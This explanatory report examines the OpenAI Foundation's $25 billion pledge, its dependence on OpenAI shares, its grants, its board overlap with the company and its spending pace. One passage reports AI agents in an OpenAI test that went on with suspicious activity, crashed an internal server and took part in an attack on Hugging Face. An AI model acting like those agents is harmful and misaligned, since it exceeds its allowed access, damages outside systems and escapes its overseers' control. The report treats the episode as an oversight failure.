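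The recipients of the rest are harder to identify. The health program names some of its grantees and describes their projects, but none of the ten latest headlines on the OpenAI Foundation news page in early November announced a list of resilience grants. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item from December 2026, reports that the Foundation had committed $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million of it. That total covers all its programs, with no separate figure for resilience.

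The resilience grants are easy to confuse with the Foundation's larger $250 million program on jobs and the economy, which it announced in late May 2026 (Heath). Zaremba explained that the economic transition belongs to the broader resilience agenda but is big enough to need its own program. Under Altman's definition of October 2025, the program would probably count toward the $25 billion. Taylor's March update suggests that it doesn't, because the update lists jobs and resilience separately and ties the $25 billion only to curing diseases and resilience.

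The other is OpenAI Group's September 2026 promise of $1 billion in subsidized access to its cybersecurity tools, along with training and technical support. The first recipients will be American organizations such as water utilities, electric grid operators and community banks. Zaremba wants to protect much the same kinds of organizations, but this commitment comes from the company and is not part of the Foundation's $25 billion.

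The Foundation does not appear to have published a figure for AI model safety, the program that deals most directly with Christiano's warning. In August 2026 it advertised for a "founding grantmaker" to build the program, investigate possible grants, recommend them to the board and help start new organizations where the field needed them. The job was still listed on the OpenAI Foundation careers page in late November, 13 months after the pledge. Other staff may have made model safety grants in the meantime, possibly with some of the $130 million.

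## Does tying the Foundation's money to OpenAI's success help its mission?

Nearly all the money behind the pledge is in OpenAI shares, and the company's leaders presented that as an advantage. In his announcement of October 28, 2025, Taylor wrote that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the nonprofit's stake will be worth, and that the nonprofit will use this wealth for philanthropy. He also wrote that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

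Achiam expanded on the timing argument for OpenAI's Forum audience that week, saying the nonprofit's good works could now "evolve in parallel with the technology" rather than come long after it.

### What happens when the shares rise or fall

So far, OpenAI's growth has made the Foundation richer, as Taylor said it would. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion at the time of the pledge. The Foundation's tax filing listed it at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, plus $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). By September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), the critics' group that includes Whitmer, put the stake at close to $200 billion.

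That gain of roughly $70 billion is almost three times the pledge, but the pledge does not appear to have grown with it. The $25 billion was 19% of the Foundation's stake in October 2025 and would be 12.5% of a $200 billion stake. Taylor never committed the Foundation to giving away a fixed share of its gains.

The shares can also fall. A 10% drop from $200 billion would cost the Foundation $20 billion, equal to most of the $25 billion it pledged. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been flat at about $50 billion for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections.

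Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations, wants the Foundation to spread its money across other investments in case AI companies lose value, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The Foundation could probably sell ordinary shares to do this and still control OpenAI through its Class N stock.

Holding AI shares can help the Foundation's mission. If AI puts millions of people out of work, OpenAI will probably be very valuable, and the Foundation will have more money to help them. But it won't have that extra money if a competitor builds the AI that does the damage. And if an OpenAI model causes a disaster, the shares would fall just when the Foundation needed money to respond.

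### When safety costs the charity money

If OpenAI delayed a model for safety reasons and its value fell by 1%, the loss would be $5 billion at the company's October 2025 valuation. The Foundation's share of that loss would be $1.3 billion, more than the $1 billion minimum it set in March 2026 for a year of giving.

OpenAI replies that the people who make safety decisions must ignore the money. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model is within the usual risk limits. Kwon said that directors of a nonprofit have a legal duty to further its mission, so the committee must decide on that basis.

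The growth argument complicates this rule. If a richer OpenAI means more money for curing disease, and curing disease serves the mission, a director could defend a hasty release on mission grounds without mentioning shareholders. The committee deliberates in private, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a director had reasoned this way.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging, but noted the lack of detail about when and why the committee had stepped in.

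The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 worried the group more. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the AI agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems.

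This account doesn't show that money influenced the staff's decisions. It does suggest that the power to halt releases has limited use against a danger that arises inside the company before release, unless someone tells the committee about it.

The attorneys general could intervene. California's attorney general said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensure OpenAI will prioritize safety and use charitable assets for their intended purpose. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the states can now sue if OpenAI breaks the agreements, and that shareholders with at least 2% of the company might be able to sue over the safety duty in its charter. But a breach is hard to spot from outside, because OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security" or published the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

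### Grants that affect OpenAI's business

Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate AI models, and the Foundation is an obvious source of money for them. Suppose a grantee finds a flaw serious enough to delay the launch of an OpenAI model. Publishing the result could lower the value of the Foundation's shares, and most of the directors responsible for the next grant also sit on the company's board. Even without being threatened, the grantee might soften its report or choose to study another company's models.

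In late 2025, soon after the recapitalization, OpenAI offered $2 million for research on AI's harms. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that some critics called this "grantwashing". They thought small grants could create conflicts of interest for researchers and discourage independent work. OpenAI had also subpoenaed several nonprofits that criticized the restructuring, looking for ties to Musk.

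PICO California, a community organizing network, had a better experience. It received $450,000 from the Foundation even though it belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. The grant put no limits on advocacy beyond the standard rules for charities, and PICO planned to stay in the coalition. That is a good sign, although a general grant to a community group is an easier test than paying someone to find faults in OpenAI's products.

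The Foundation's funding of health data creates a milder conflict of interest. OpenAI sells AI models for life sciences research and could use the datasets the Foundation pays for, but its competitors can use them too because grantees will publish the data. The conflict would be more serious if the Foundation chose datasets to suit OpenAI's products or gave the company early access.

The Foundation also lets its community grantees use any company's AI or none, so those grants don't have to bring customers to OpenAI. This protection would be weaker if the Foundation's AI Resources team mostly handed out OpenAI's models.

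The Foundation could also end up covering the company's expenses. In June 2026 it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain pointed out that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing company money to the same project. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have contributed its own money, the Foundation's contribution saved the company money and added nothing for workers.

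### Two boards with nine directors in common

In January 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Christiano joined only the Foundation's board, in September. Nine of the 11 directors now serve on both boards, two more than in January but a slightly smaller share.

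Both states had given the Foundation a year to add a second director who serves only on its board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' scorecard from October 2026, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline, but calls it the bare minimum. The Delaware Department of Justice's version of the requirement is the clearest. It calls for two such directors, including the committee's chair, and the Foundation now has two in Kolter and Christiano.

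California's memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. Under a strict reading, someone who was already on the board in October 2025 would have to give up a seat at the company, and Christiano, who was new, would not count. The critics don't read it that way in their scorecard, and the looser reading may well be what both sides intended.

Directors who sit on both boards know the company's plans at first hand, which could help them oversee it. But on the company's board they can weigh profit in most decisions, while on the Foundation's board their duty is to the mission. California requires them to take annual training on the difference, partly from the company's chief compliance officer. Investors also have some power over them because, as Wiblin noted on 80,000 Hours, a two-thirds vote can remove a director from the company's board. At the time,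 three of the safety committee's four members sat on the company's board.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark is the usual example of a charity that controls a successful company and is funded by its shares in it. Critics of OpenAI told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and a record of large, predictable grants. So a charity can depend on one company's success without sharing directors with that company.

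The Foundation's independence also depends on its staff. The company must lend the Foundation employees and technology for free, and under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree about how much is reasonable. This arrangement makes sense for setting up a grants database, but a borrowed employee who helped the safety committee would be checking colleagues they would later have to work with again.

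In November 2025 Whitmer therefore called for the committee to have its own staff. He told 80,000 Hours that leaving the job to four volunteer directors would be "a big failure mode".

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026. Later that year it advertised more than 20 jobs, highlighting openings in grant operations, recruitment and its two main programs. It describes itself as operating independently of the company, but by September Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that any Foundation employee was dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation still had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", a narrower role than Whitmer was asking for, and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

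### Has the money arrived before AGI?

Achiam was right that the new structure lets the nonprofit spend sooner than the old one would have. But the 2025 tax filing shows only about $41 million in grants, or 0.02% of the $167 billion. Nearly all of that grant money appears to be the $40.5 million for 208 community nonprofits described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The recapitalization closed only two months before the end of 2025, so 2026 is a fairer test.

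The Foundation later said it was "well on our way" to its March 2026 goal of at least $1 billion in a year. TMTPost reported in December that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The Foundation does not appear to have published either figure.

The Foundation's announcements make the approved total believable. They include about $225 million for two health science programs, $100 million for hepatitis C, $130 million for resilience grants, $250 million for the jobs program and $50 million for the second round of community grants. That adds up to about $755 million, if the Foundation has approved all of the jobs money. Its news page also lists projects for cities and small farmers that could account for some of the rest. The amount paid out is harder to check, because a charity can approve a grant in one year and pay it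 over several.

| Yearly spending | Share of $167 billion | Time to spend $25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, the minimum set in March 2026 | 0.6% | 25 years |
| $1.5 billion, the reported rate of approvals | 0.9% | About 17 years |
| $8.35 billion, a 5% payout | 5% | 3 years |

Aprill concludes that the OpenAI Foundation is still a public charity, so the 5% payout rule does not apply to it. But the rule does indicate how much a private foundation of similar wealth would have to give away.

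The first two rows count every grant toward the pledge, which favors the Foundation. Only about $355 million of the $755 million clearly belongs to health or resilience, or $455 million with the hepatitis C grant. If those proportions held, the Foundation would take between 41 and 53 years to fulfill the pledge at $1 billion a year in total grants.

Given OpenAI's own forecasts, this pace is hard to reconcile with the timing argument. Achiam spoke in October 2025 of AGI "within a few years". Altman has since said he expects that by the end of 2026 the company will have an internal system he would call AGI, according to Not For Private Gain. On either forecast, the Foundation would spend most of the $25 billion after AGI arrives.

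As a new charity, the Foundation has good reasons to start slowly. It needs people who can tell good projects from bad ones, and it had almost none before March. Its spending could rise quickly once they are in place.

The growth argument also gives the Foundation a reason to wait. Shares sold for $1 billion in October 2025 would have been worth about $1.5 billion by September 2026. Taylor's timing argument is a reason to sell instead, and he didn't explain how the board should choose between the two. Waiting might make sense for some medical research, if the extra money paid for enough extra science to justify the delay to patients. It makes much less sense for AI resilience, because Zaremba's whole case is that society must build its protections alongside the technology.

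### Turning shares into cash

The Foundation began 2025 with little cash, so it must have obtained more cash in order to pay out several hundred million dollars. It has not said publicly whether it sold shares, borrowed against them or received cash from OpenAI Group.

A shortage of buyers probably doesn't explain the current pace. Raising $1 billion would have meant selling about 0.7% of the Foundation's stake at its end-of-2025 value. But raising more than $8 billion every year would be harder while OpenAI remains private.

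A public listing, reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner, would give the shares a market price and many more potential buyers. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation would keep its power to appoint directors, and the safety committee its contractual rights, after a listing.

The group also asked whether some of the Foundation's shares could go to the US government. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the government a 5% stake, but it hasn't said whether its own contribution would be new shares or existing ones, including the Foundation's. At the October 2025 price, 5% of OpenAI was worth $25 billion, the same as the entire pledge.
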